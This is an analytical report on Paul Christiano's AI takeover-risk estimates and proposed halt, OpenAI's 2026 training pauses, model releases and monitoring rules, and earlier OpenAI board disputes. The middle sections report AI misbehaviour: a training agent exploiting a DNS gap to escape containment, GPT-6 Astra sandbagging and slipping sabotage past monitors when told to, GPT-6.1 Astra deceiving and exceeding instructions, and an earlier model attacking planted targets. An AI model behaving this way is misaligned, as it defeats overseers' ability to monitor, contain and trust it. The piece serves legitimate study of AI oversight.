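The risk in a race alone doesn't determine the overall risk. Suppose the one-year risk of a takeover is 20% if developers race and 5% if they slow down. Christiano's overall 10% would then imply a one-in-three chance of a race. If a slowdown removed the risk completely, it would imply an even chance. He has published neither the likelihood of a race nor the risk in a slowdown, so readers can't tell from his conditional figures how much his overall view changed.

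The two overall estimates for one year are easier to compare. Christiano didn't call his November figure "all-things-considered", but he immediately contrasted it with the higher risk if developers went full speed ahead, so he was presumably assuming they would be somewhat cautious. If so, his estimate rose from 4% to about 10% in under ten weeks.

Christiano seems to have meant 10% as an actual estimate, because he also said that the risk would be significantly more than 10% without precautions. His remarks about the previous weeks also make it hard to believe that only his wording had changed. Still, the increase may be smaller than it looks. People often compare small risks by ratio, and by ratio even 4% is "more like 10% than 1%", since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

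He didn't update his estimate of a 15% risk over three years. If the risk had risen only in the first year, and the later two stayed as his September figures implied, the three-year total would be about 20%. If the risk were 10% in each year, the total would be about 27%.

The estimates for a race are reasonably consistent. In Toronto, Christiano thought much of the danger lay towards the end of the three years, which would put the first year's risk somewhat below the 21% implied by a constant yearly risk. On the podcast he put it significantly above 10%. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and, if it arrives, an even chance of taking over within that year, the risk is about 17%, between those bounds. This agreement suggests that Christiano was describing the same view on both occasions, though it doesn't prove that any of the numbers is right.

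Reports often left out the conditions. Wilkins's article applied the coin flip to a single year. If that risk stayed constant, people would have a one-in-eight chance of still being in control after three years, which is far more pessimistic than anything Christiano said. Mowshowitz kept the condition about racing but gave no period. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gave the right period but described the condition as AI companies failing to take "proactive steps". That is looser than what Christiano said in Toronto, because a company could take many proactive steps and still build AI as fast as it can.

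### The case for a halt

The worry about speed led Christiano to his most practical proposal. He wants developers to stop improving pre-training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data, and reinforcement learning. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as Constantin reported. His argument has four premises:

1. Developers may be within a year of building superintelligence.
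2. They will probably need to slow down on the way there to keep control.
3. A slowdown will help only if an adversary can't take the models or methods and carry on.
4. At present, an adversary probably could.

If all four are true, every improvement a company makes now could also help a less careful rival. The company might later see its models going wrong and want to stop, but an adversary with its methods might continue, leaving the company unable to contain a danger it had created. Christiano also considered this bad for American national security.

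He included training methods as well as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are enormous files, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them. A training method may fit into a few pages of code or one employee's memory, and methods also spread without theft when researchers change jobs or talk to one another. Methods may also be more valuable than weights, because a thief who understands them isn't limited to one model and can train better ones.

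Public evidence supports the fourth premise. Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and had reached Slack, the companies' internal messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code. He thought they had enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work.

The intruders at OpenAI came from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. There were three of them, and they used Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, wrote that they took control of two employees' accounts in July. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, reported in September that they had reached the company's code on GitHub, a service where programmers store and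 edit software. At Anthropic, a team testing the company's defences got into Slack through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of a series of recent hacks.

These intruders were friendly, and a company may guard its weights separately from its code, so reaching the code doesn't mean an intruder could copy the weights. But an intelligence service has more people, money and patience than a three-person team, and it can recruit a company's employees or get its own people hired. If Claude made up for skill the intruders lacked, other attackers could get the same help, because anyone can buy access to similar models.

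Christiano estimated that fixing the problem would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months, which is about as long as he thinks superintelligence might take to arrive. If companies improve their methods and their security at the same time, the methods may improve faster, whereas a halt would give security staff time to catch up.

In Toronto, Christiano had suggested that companies not train bigger models, which would still let them look for better methods. Halting algorithmic progress would stop that research but still allow larger training runs with existing methods, so the two proposals work best together.

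Many of the security measures that keep foreign governments and other thieves from copying a model's weights would also make it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company. They would help less against agents that already have permission to work on the company's code, which automated researchers need.

Accounts of the proposal differ on when the halt should end. Patel and Constantin described it as lasting until the companies can secure their work. Mowshowitz summarized it as lasting until both security and alignment are ready. Adding alignment would probably make the halt much longer, because Christiano doubts every current approach to it. Security is a more practical condition, because outside experts can test it by trying to break in.

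### Objections to the halt

Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say what anyone's position was. In Toronto he had treated competition as the main obstacle to slowing down. The two statements are compatible if an agreement between the two companies would remove their fear of each other, but Google and other developers could still continue.

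One objection is that companies can improve their security without stopping research, as they are already trying to do. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported on 24 November that OpenAI was recruiting from the CIA as foreign spies targeted AI companies. The head of Strider, which specialises in economic espionage, told her source that spies now target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries. But new staff need time to rebuild systems that thousands of employees use every day, and in the meantime researchers keep adding to what a spy could take. The objection is weaker if the dangerous improvements could arrive within months than if they are years away.

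American developers could also lose their lead by halting, even if nobody steals anything. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and face an even chance that an adversary will steal everything if they carry on, so the expected loss from theft is six months of lead. If the adversary kept advancing at full speed, they would lose just as much in a six-month halt and twice as much in a 12-month halt. Christiano's supporters can reply that rivals who copy American methods would slow down too, because there would be less to copy. They can also argue that a lead is most valuable when a company needs to stop, which is when Harjas fears theft would erase it. The case for a halt therefore depends on facts that are hard to establish, including how far ahead American companies are and how much their rivals rely on their work.

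The same concern is stronger for a company that halts alone. In early November, the blogger Scott Alexander had argued against pauses by a single company. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, defines the pause in its own terms, and moves the researchers to alignment and products. If others don't follow, it resumes. Irving disputed that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to obtain, because such a promise commits a company to acting on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. A temporary halt would limit what OpenAI could lose by going first, but it would do less to protect secrets if the company resumed before fixing its security.

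Some people fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy argued that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. He considered never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had dismissed this worry a few weeks earlier. She argued that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable, and that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny beside those of regulating too little. Grace seems right that a pause would not be permanent. But wolajacy's point about investors still matters to a company with large debts or expensive data centres under construction, which might not survive a long halt even if the field did.

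People also disagree about when to pause. Patel subtitled the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, a pause would have more support, and people would use it better, once the danger was more obvious. Christiano's answer, given in Toronto, is that the danger might arrive too fast for anyone to respond.

The hardest practical problem is deciding what counts as improving a training method. Better graders and fixes for cheating, which Christiano thinks would help with safety for now, are also changes to reinforcement learning. His best-known invention, RLHF, made models both easier to control and more useful. A strict halt would stop some safety research, but an exception for safety would encourage companies to describe ordinary research as safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic would need someone to judge the difficult cases,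 and neither would want to show its secret methods to the other.

His estimate of six to 12 months may also be optimistic. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Companies might shut out teams like Hacktron's within months and still be far from the top of that scale. If the halt ends when security is merely much better, China may still be able to steal what matters. Waiting until security can stop China could take years, which would strengthen the objections about investment and rivals.

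The argument is most persuasive for a halt of several months with published security targets, which would address the break-ins that have already happened. To justify an open-ended halt, Christiano would need to explain why American rivals and foreign governments wouldn't catch up without stealing anything.

### Speaking as a private citizen

Patel wrote in the episode notes that Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, "though here he is speaking as a private citizen". Constantin reported that Christiano stressed this himself and said he was not relaying the board's views.

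The disclaimer makes clear that Christiano was giving his own opinions. Neither the Foundation nor the PBC has adopted his 10% figure or his proposal to stop improving algorithms, and OpenAI launched new models that same week. A single director can't commit the organisation to anything in a podcast interview. The disclaimer also lets him argue for a halt without implying that the board has debated one or that he has lost a vote on it.

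Christiano's duties of loyalty and confidentiality as a director apply in a podcast interview as they do in a committee meeting, and OpenAI could object to a disclosure in either place.

Christiano published his September estimate on the day OpenAI announced his appointment, so it could hardly have reflected anything he saw on the SSC. By November he had been a member for almost ten weeks. He attributed his greater alarm to public evidence, and that may be the whole explanation. But a forecaster can't easily work out what he would believe if he had never seen a particular document. The 10% estimate would reveal a little about any confidential information that influenced it, but if he managed to exclude such information, the estimate may not be what he really believes.

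Listeners also can't tell from the disclaimer whether Christiano's claim about security rests only on public reports. It may, since Hacktron's break-in was public and an outsider could guess that access to a company's shared code would expose much of its research. But Christiano sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's security, so when he says that intruders could have extracted most of the company's research, it sounds like more than a guess.

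Christiano refused to say who supports a pause. Although he could call for a halt as a private citizen, he wasn't free to tell the public how his colleagues had responded to the idea. Support at OpenAI and Anthropic is one of the most important facts for judging whether his proposal could succeed, and a director is well placed to know something about support at OpenAI.

The interview may also affect his work on the committee. If OpenAI asks the SSC to review research that would improve its training methods, Christiano will already have said publicly that such research should stop. Colleagues could complain that he had prejudged the matter, though this isn't a conflict of interest in the usual sense, since he doesn't stand to gain from a halt and directors can have opinions about matters they review. If he voted to let the research continue, listeners would want to know what had reassured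 him, and he might not be free to tell them.

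## What OpenAI paused, withheld and released, August to November 2026

When Christiano called for a halt on the podcast, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice since the summer and shelved a model it had planned to launch in October. In the same months it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated capable of attacking many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in the week of the interview. Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September, after the first pause and the first release, so he could have influenced only the later decisions.

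Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The SSC therefore acts after management, and it might only read management's report or might go as far as requiring a delay. Its proceedings are confidential, so a company announcement that doesn't mention the SSC is weak evidence about its role.

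### The August pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. On 7 August it disclosed that, based on tests of its then-unreleased model Astra, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this first. A model at that level needs strong safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

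OpenAI gave its fullest account on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

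The company's reason was that its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of its models' capabilities. Before July it had concentrated its monitoring on models that staff used internally and on its biggest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored some other work involving tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token it produces (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

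OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. That is a lot for a company short of chips, and it is some evidence that the change was more than public relations. The company also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much the pause had cost.

Of the two leading developers, only OpenAI slowed down. Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A public pause was a commercial risk because it gave a rival time to catch up or pull ahead, but it may also have reassured investors and regulators after an embarrassing attack.

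OpenAI did not say who had ordered the pause and did not mention the SSC. It announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after telling the public it was on hold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model on 3 September.

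OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the rating. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a machine running a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

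Such a model could do harm if criminals used it or if it acted against its instructions. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. It refused 91.5% of the time on a set of prompts meant to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers and released the rest in stages. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

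OpenAI tested how Astra behaved when nobody was misusing it by giving it the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July attack and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this striking improvement. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and in most of these tests it had to instruct the model to evade monitoring.

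In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, but this could mean either that it misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more. Suppose the monitors flagged 80 of Sol's 100 offences and 40 of Astra's. If they caught Astra's offences at the same rate as Sol's, Astra committed 50. If they caught only 40% of them, it committed 100, as many as Sol. The tests with tempting targets are less affected by this problem because they record what a model does, whatever it writes. However, a model that recognised the trap would also leave the target alone.

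The SSC clearly has authority over the release of a Critical model. *Path to Astra* and the *Safety overview* don't mention the committee, but both mainly summarize test results, so it may still have been involved. Outsiders could check some of the claims. Maintainers of the affected software could confirm the two new flaws, and customers could see how Astra handled their requests. But repeating the most important test would require a copy of Astra without its cyber safeguards, which OpenAI has good reason not to share.

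### The halt from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, soon after the August improvements, an agent training on information-search tasks found a gap in its environment's handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures.

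Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, staff should have paused within 30 minutes unless they could rule out the alarm. They may have missed that deadline because the kill switch failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports, rather than because they were undecided. OpenAI's remedy fits that explanation. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system doesn't rely on each researcher having written a working stop function, and if it breaks down, the models stop too.

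OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. The escape was minor, since the agent had only asked a chatbot some questions. Agents had done worse in May and June, and staff had let the tests continue. The company's decision to stop its most valuable work this time is the best evidence from the four months that its habits had changed.

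The episode reflects less well on the August safeguards. OpenAI had restarted its large run once those requirements were in place, and 23 days later an agent found a way to the internet. The company then had its strongest models attack its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists some of the results, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (programs that imitate a separate computer), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that the company had meant to isolate. Finding such holes this way is much better than finding them during a training run. But each round of hardening had left some behind, so the last round may well have done so too.

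Christiano had been on the SSC for 11 days when the halt began. It is unclear whether he or the committee had anything to do with it.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still halted, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier that day that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would do more than it had been asked to without checking back (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

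These failings matter more to Christiano's argument than Astra's skill at hacking. An agent that exceeds its instructions is pursuing something other than what people asked for, and one that deceives them makes this harder to detect. The failings were also a surprise, because only four weeks earlier OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. Alignment does not necessarily improve with each new model, even within the same family.

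Another possibility is that OpenAI had become better at finding problems. By 22 September, the company had revised some of its alignment tests and run the older model on the new versions, according to the update log of GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI (2026) publishes its safety results. If GPT-6.1 failed harder tests, the decision is stronger evidence of better testing than of a decline in the model.

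Jain explained the decision in public, but that doesn't establish who made it. The company's staff may have stopped the release before the SSC needed to, or the committee may have asked for more fixes than managers could make by October. Outsiders know that the model did not go on sale, but they can't tell much from the announcement about how close it came.

The decision also concerned release, and a company that withholds a model from customers can still study it, use it for research or learn from it when training the next one. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, which is the right aim, but it is unclear what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 after September.

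The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", the kind of full, evidence-based argument that engineers make for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework, so it had not yet committed to a standard that outsiders could hold it to.

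### The November rules and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* came out on 18 November, two days after Christiano's interview. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards each time before it moves to the next stage. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
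| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and businesses use it | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

If the evidence for safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the SSC oversees those decisions. This helps Christiano because the committee's power to stop training is disputed, and the company itself has placed research decisions under the committee's oversight. Oversight is weaker than a veto, but the PBC would now find it harder to argue that an unreleased model is outside the committee's remit.

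OpenAI's reasons for strict controls during research closely resemble Christiano's own arguments. Models at that stage may not have finished their safety training. Researchers also use them on a larger scale than customers do. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents it assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Training involves so many actions that no person looks at each one. OpenAI concluded that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it isolates the models.

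The rules are weaker once staff start using a model for their work, when it can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before giving a model this access, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and afterwards it monitors everything the model does. But OpenAI no longer has the protection of isolating the model, as it did during research. It relies instead on the model's alignment and on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade when researchers told it to.

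This is also when AI systems speed up AI research the most, since an automated researcher is of little use if it can't work on the code. These systems are Christiano's main short-term worry. A company can isolate a model much more easily during a test than while the model is rebuilding the company's software.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same week, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 in September. Safety testing worked as intended if OpenAI used that time to find and remove the causes of the deception. It would be more worrying if OpenAI trained and adjusted new versions until one passed, because a model can also learn to pass the tests by hiding the behavior they are meant to detect.

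### Automating AI research

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher, the development Christiano fears most, by March 2028. That is 18 months after the announcement, the same period as in the prediction Christiano cited when he joined the board.

OpenAI already uses agents for research on a large scale, including 10,000 for the Navier–Stokes problem. That is still some way from automating an AI researcher's whole job, which involves many interdependent tasks. An agent that succeeded at half of such tasks would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time if nobody corrected it. In practice people do correct agents, but a fully automated researcher would have to work without that help.

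Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within 12 months if developers didn't slow down. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is 16 months after the interview, and superintelligence within 12 months would require someone to beat that target by a wide margin. The target fits his three-year estimate better. If OpenAI meets it, and six months of automated research are enough for an intelligence explosion, superintelligence would arrive around September 2028.

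### How this compares with Christiano's halt

On the podcast, Christiano asked developers to stop improving pre-training and reinforcement learning until they could protect their methods from theft. In August, OpenAI had stopped its largest runs but continued smaller experiments, which researchers use to try out many new methods. Christiano's proposal would have stopped those experiments but not necessarily the large runs. OpenAI's pause was closer to his suggestion in Toronto that companies not train bigger models for now, but it lasted only weeks and the company chose when to end it.

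OpenAI also had a different aim from Christiano. It was mainly trying to contain its models, while he wanted to protect them from theft. Some of the work serves both purposes. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI began encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, and reduced the permanent access that people and programs have in its research systems.

As part of its August work, OpenAI also improved the models that score other models' behavior during reinforcement learning, to catch more cheating. A strict halt would have forbidden this safety measure.

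### OpenAI's case for continuing

OpenAI's leaders acknowledge much of the danger. In a policy document, OpenAI quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". In the same document, the company promised to work for common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It disagrees with Christiano about what to do until those approaches exist.

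One of OpenAI's arguments is that better models make everyone safer from hackers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In August the company also predicted that models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so safeguards would strengthen as models improved.

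This is a good reason to use existing models for security, which Christiano's halt would allow, but a weaker reason to keep improving training methods. Astra can already find flaws in hardened browsers, so OpenAI probably doesn't need to invent better algorithms to secure its own network. The argument would be stronger if attackers were about to obtain much better models from a developer that had not stopped. A company that uses one model to monitor another also needs to be able to trust the monitor, and OpenAI's findings about Astra and its monitors make that harder.

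Its other argument concerns competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about the disadvantage of holding back alone. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

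That is a sensible place to start, and it is notable because the company's newest flagship had just become harder to monitor than the model before it. The proposal left open where the first limit would fall and what a developer would have to do to pass, so it could stop a model like Astra or let it through. Christiano also wants common standards, but he thinks developers should stop improving their methods now, while they are still negotiating.

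The competitive argument is strongest against a long halt by OpenAI alone. It is less convincing as a case against every pause, because OpenAI paused twice in two months, once while its main rival refused to, and still released two versions of Astra by mid-November.

### Two readings of the record

OpenAI stopped valuable training over a minor escape and gave up a product launch over deception, which some may see as evidence that its oversight is working. Others may argue that the oversight mostly slows releases, while the most dangerous work goes on inside the company, where customers never see it. Judging between these views requires knowing who made the decisions and how much anyone else could check.

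| Decision | Who explained it | The SSC's part | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | OpenAI's post leaves it out | The July attack that led to it, which METR and Redwood Research also investigated |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, in several posts and a system card | The two main posts leave it out | The released model's behavior and the new flaws it found |
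| September halt | OpenAI, in an incident report and later posts | Unclear | Little, since the timings are OpenAI's own |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain | Unclear | That the model did not go on sale |

Both pauses interrupted training, and the November rules apply to models that OpenAI may never sell, so the second reading is wrong if it means that OpenAI restrains only its products. The company also chose to publish embarrassing results, such as Astra's ability to evade monitors.

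But both pauses were short, and they ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own repairs. Neither changed OpenAI's goal of automating AI research. OpenAI has shown that it will stop for a few weeks to fix a specific problem, but not that it would stop for many months if nobody knew how to make the next model trustworthy, which is the situation Christiano expects.

The record is also better evidence about OpenAI's managers than about the SSC, the committee that oversees them, because the managers could have made each decision without it. A harder test of the committee would be a training run that it wanted to stop and managers wanted to continue. The two delays that Kolter described in *Musk v. Altman* concerned releases, and the company had accepted them.

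More outside evidence may follow. On 16 November, the day of the podcast, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, under agreed rules for publication and disputes. This is close to the externally verifiable results Christiano asked for in September. The assessments' value will depend on what OpenAI lets the assessors see and publish, and on whether staff feel free to talk to them after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October.

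## Earlier disputes over speaking out at OpenAI

Like Christiano, Helen Toner publicly criticised OpenAI while she was a director. She did so in October 2023 and had left the board by the end of November. Three years later, a few weeks after Christiano joined the board, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One said he had heard that he was fired for how he had talked to an outside evaluator. People dispute how much speaking out had to do with Toner's departure and the firings.

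### Toner's paper

Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and had been on OpenAI's board since 2021. With Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, she wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Promises are easy to make, so the three looked at "costly signals", statements or actions that hurt the sender if the sender doesn't follow through. A company that delays a product over safety, for example, gives up revenue.

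OpenAI came up in a few pages on private companies. Toner and her co-authors credited it with publishing a system card that set out GPT-4's risks, but thought the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had drowned out this signal. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, and so avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They also listed other people's criticisms of OpenAI, including over copyright and the working conditions of those who labelled its data.

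The press had already reported most of this, and none of it was secret. It was unusual because a director had published it and because the comparison favored OpenAI's rival.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, objected to the paper. In an email to colleagues that *The New York Times* saw, he wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that they disagreed about how much damage she had done. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis.

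Altman had a point that a director's words carry weight. In November 2026, California quoted Christiano's September statement in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the kind of use Altman feared. But if directors were barred from saying anything a regulator could quote, they could not criticise the company at all.

Altman then tried to have Toner removed. Charles Duhigg reported in *The New Yorker* that Altman approached other directors one at a time, and that when they talked to each other, some felt he had misrepresented what the others thought. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to directors to push her out. A person familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

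### The board fires Altman

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it did not mention Toner's paper.

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors at the time: three who worked for the company (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist) and three outsiders (Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley). Sutskever sided with the outsiders, which gave them the four votes they needed to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as the board's chair.

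Toner explained her reasons in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, he had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. By her account, they were already seriously discussing firing him when he tried to remove her, so the paper was not the cause, though his reaction to it gave them another reason to distrust him.

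Sutskever had reached a similar view separately. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

The board that took over hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him, and that the directors had acted within their discretion when they did. The Decoder wrote that the investigation cleared Altman, which is only partly right. The firm traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited these findings when he responded to Toner's podcast interview.

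Toner also described a loss of trust, so the two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. A director can stop trusting a chief executive who misinforms her about safety processes without believing that any particular product is unsafe. The accounts differ on whether Altman deserved that distrust. OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

### Why the decision did not last

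The four directors gave way within five days, even though the nonprofit controlled the business and its investors had no legal power to overrule them.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab, with jobs for any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

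Many employees sincerely wanted Altman back, but they also had money at stake. Some were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without him.

On Friday, the directors had been choosing between OpenAI under Altman and OpenAI under someone else. Because of the threat to leave, by Monday the alternative to taking him back was a Microsoft lab under Altman, staffed by most of OpenAI's researchers and outside the nonprofit's control. Even a director who completely distrusted him therefore had reason to prefer having him back at OpenAI.

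Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That is defensible, because OpenAI's mission was to make sure that AI benefits humanity, which did not require the company to survive. But a collapse would have served the mission only if it had slowed or improved AI development, and the researchers were ready to continue their work at Microsoft.

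The directors' secrecy also hurt them. Toner said they gave no warning because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had found out. But even after the dismissal, they showed staff no evidence and offered little more than the one vague sentence about candour. Emmett Shear, their second interim chief executive in three days, reportedly threatened to leave unless they documented their reasons. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors most of them had never dealt with.

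Altman needed the directors' agreement to return, so they won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, whom Fortune (2024) described as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), left the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, according to Silicon UK.

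The paper therefore played a smaller part in Toner's departure from the board than the order of events suggests. Altman tried to remove her over it, but he had not succeeded when the board fired him. She lost her seat in the settlement that followed his firing, as did McCauley and Sutskever, who had nothing to do with the paper.

### Complaints from employees in 2024

A few weeks after Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety, and Izmailov had spent time on the same team.

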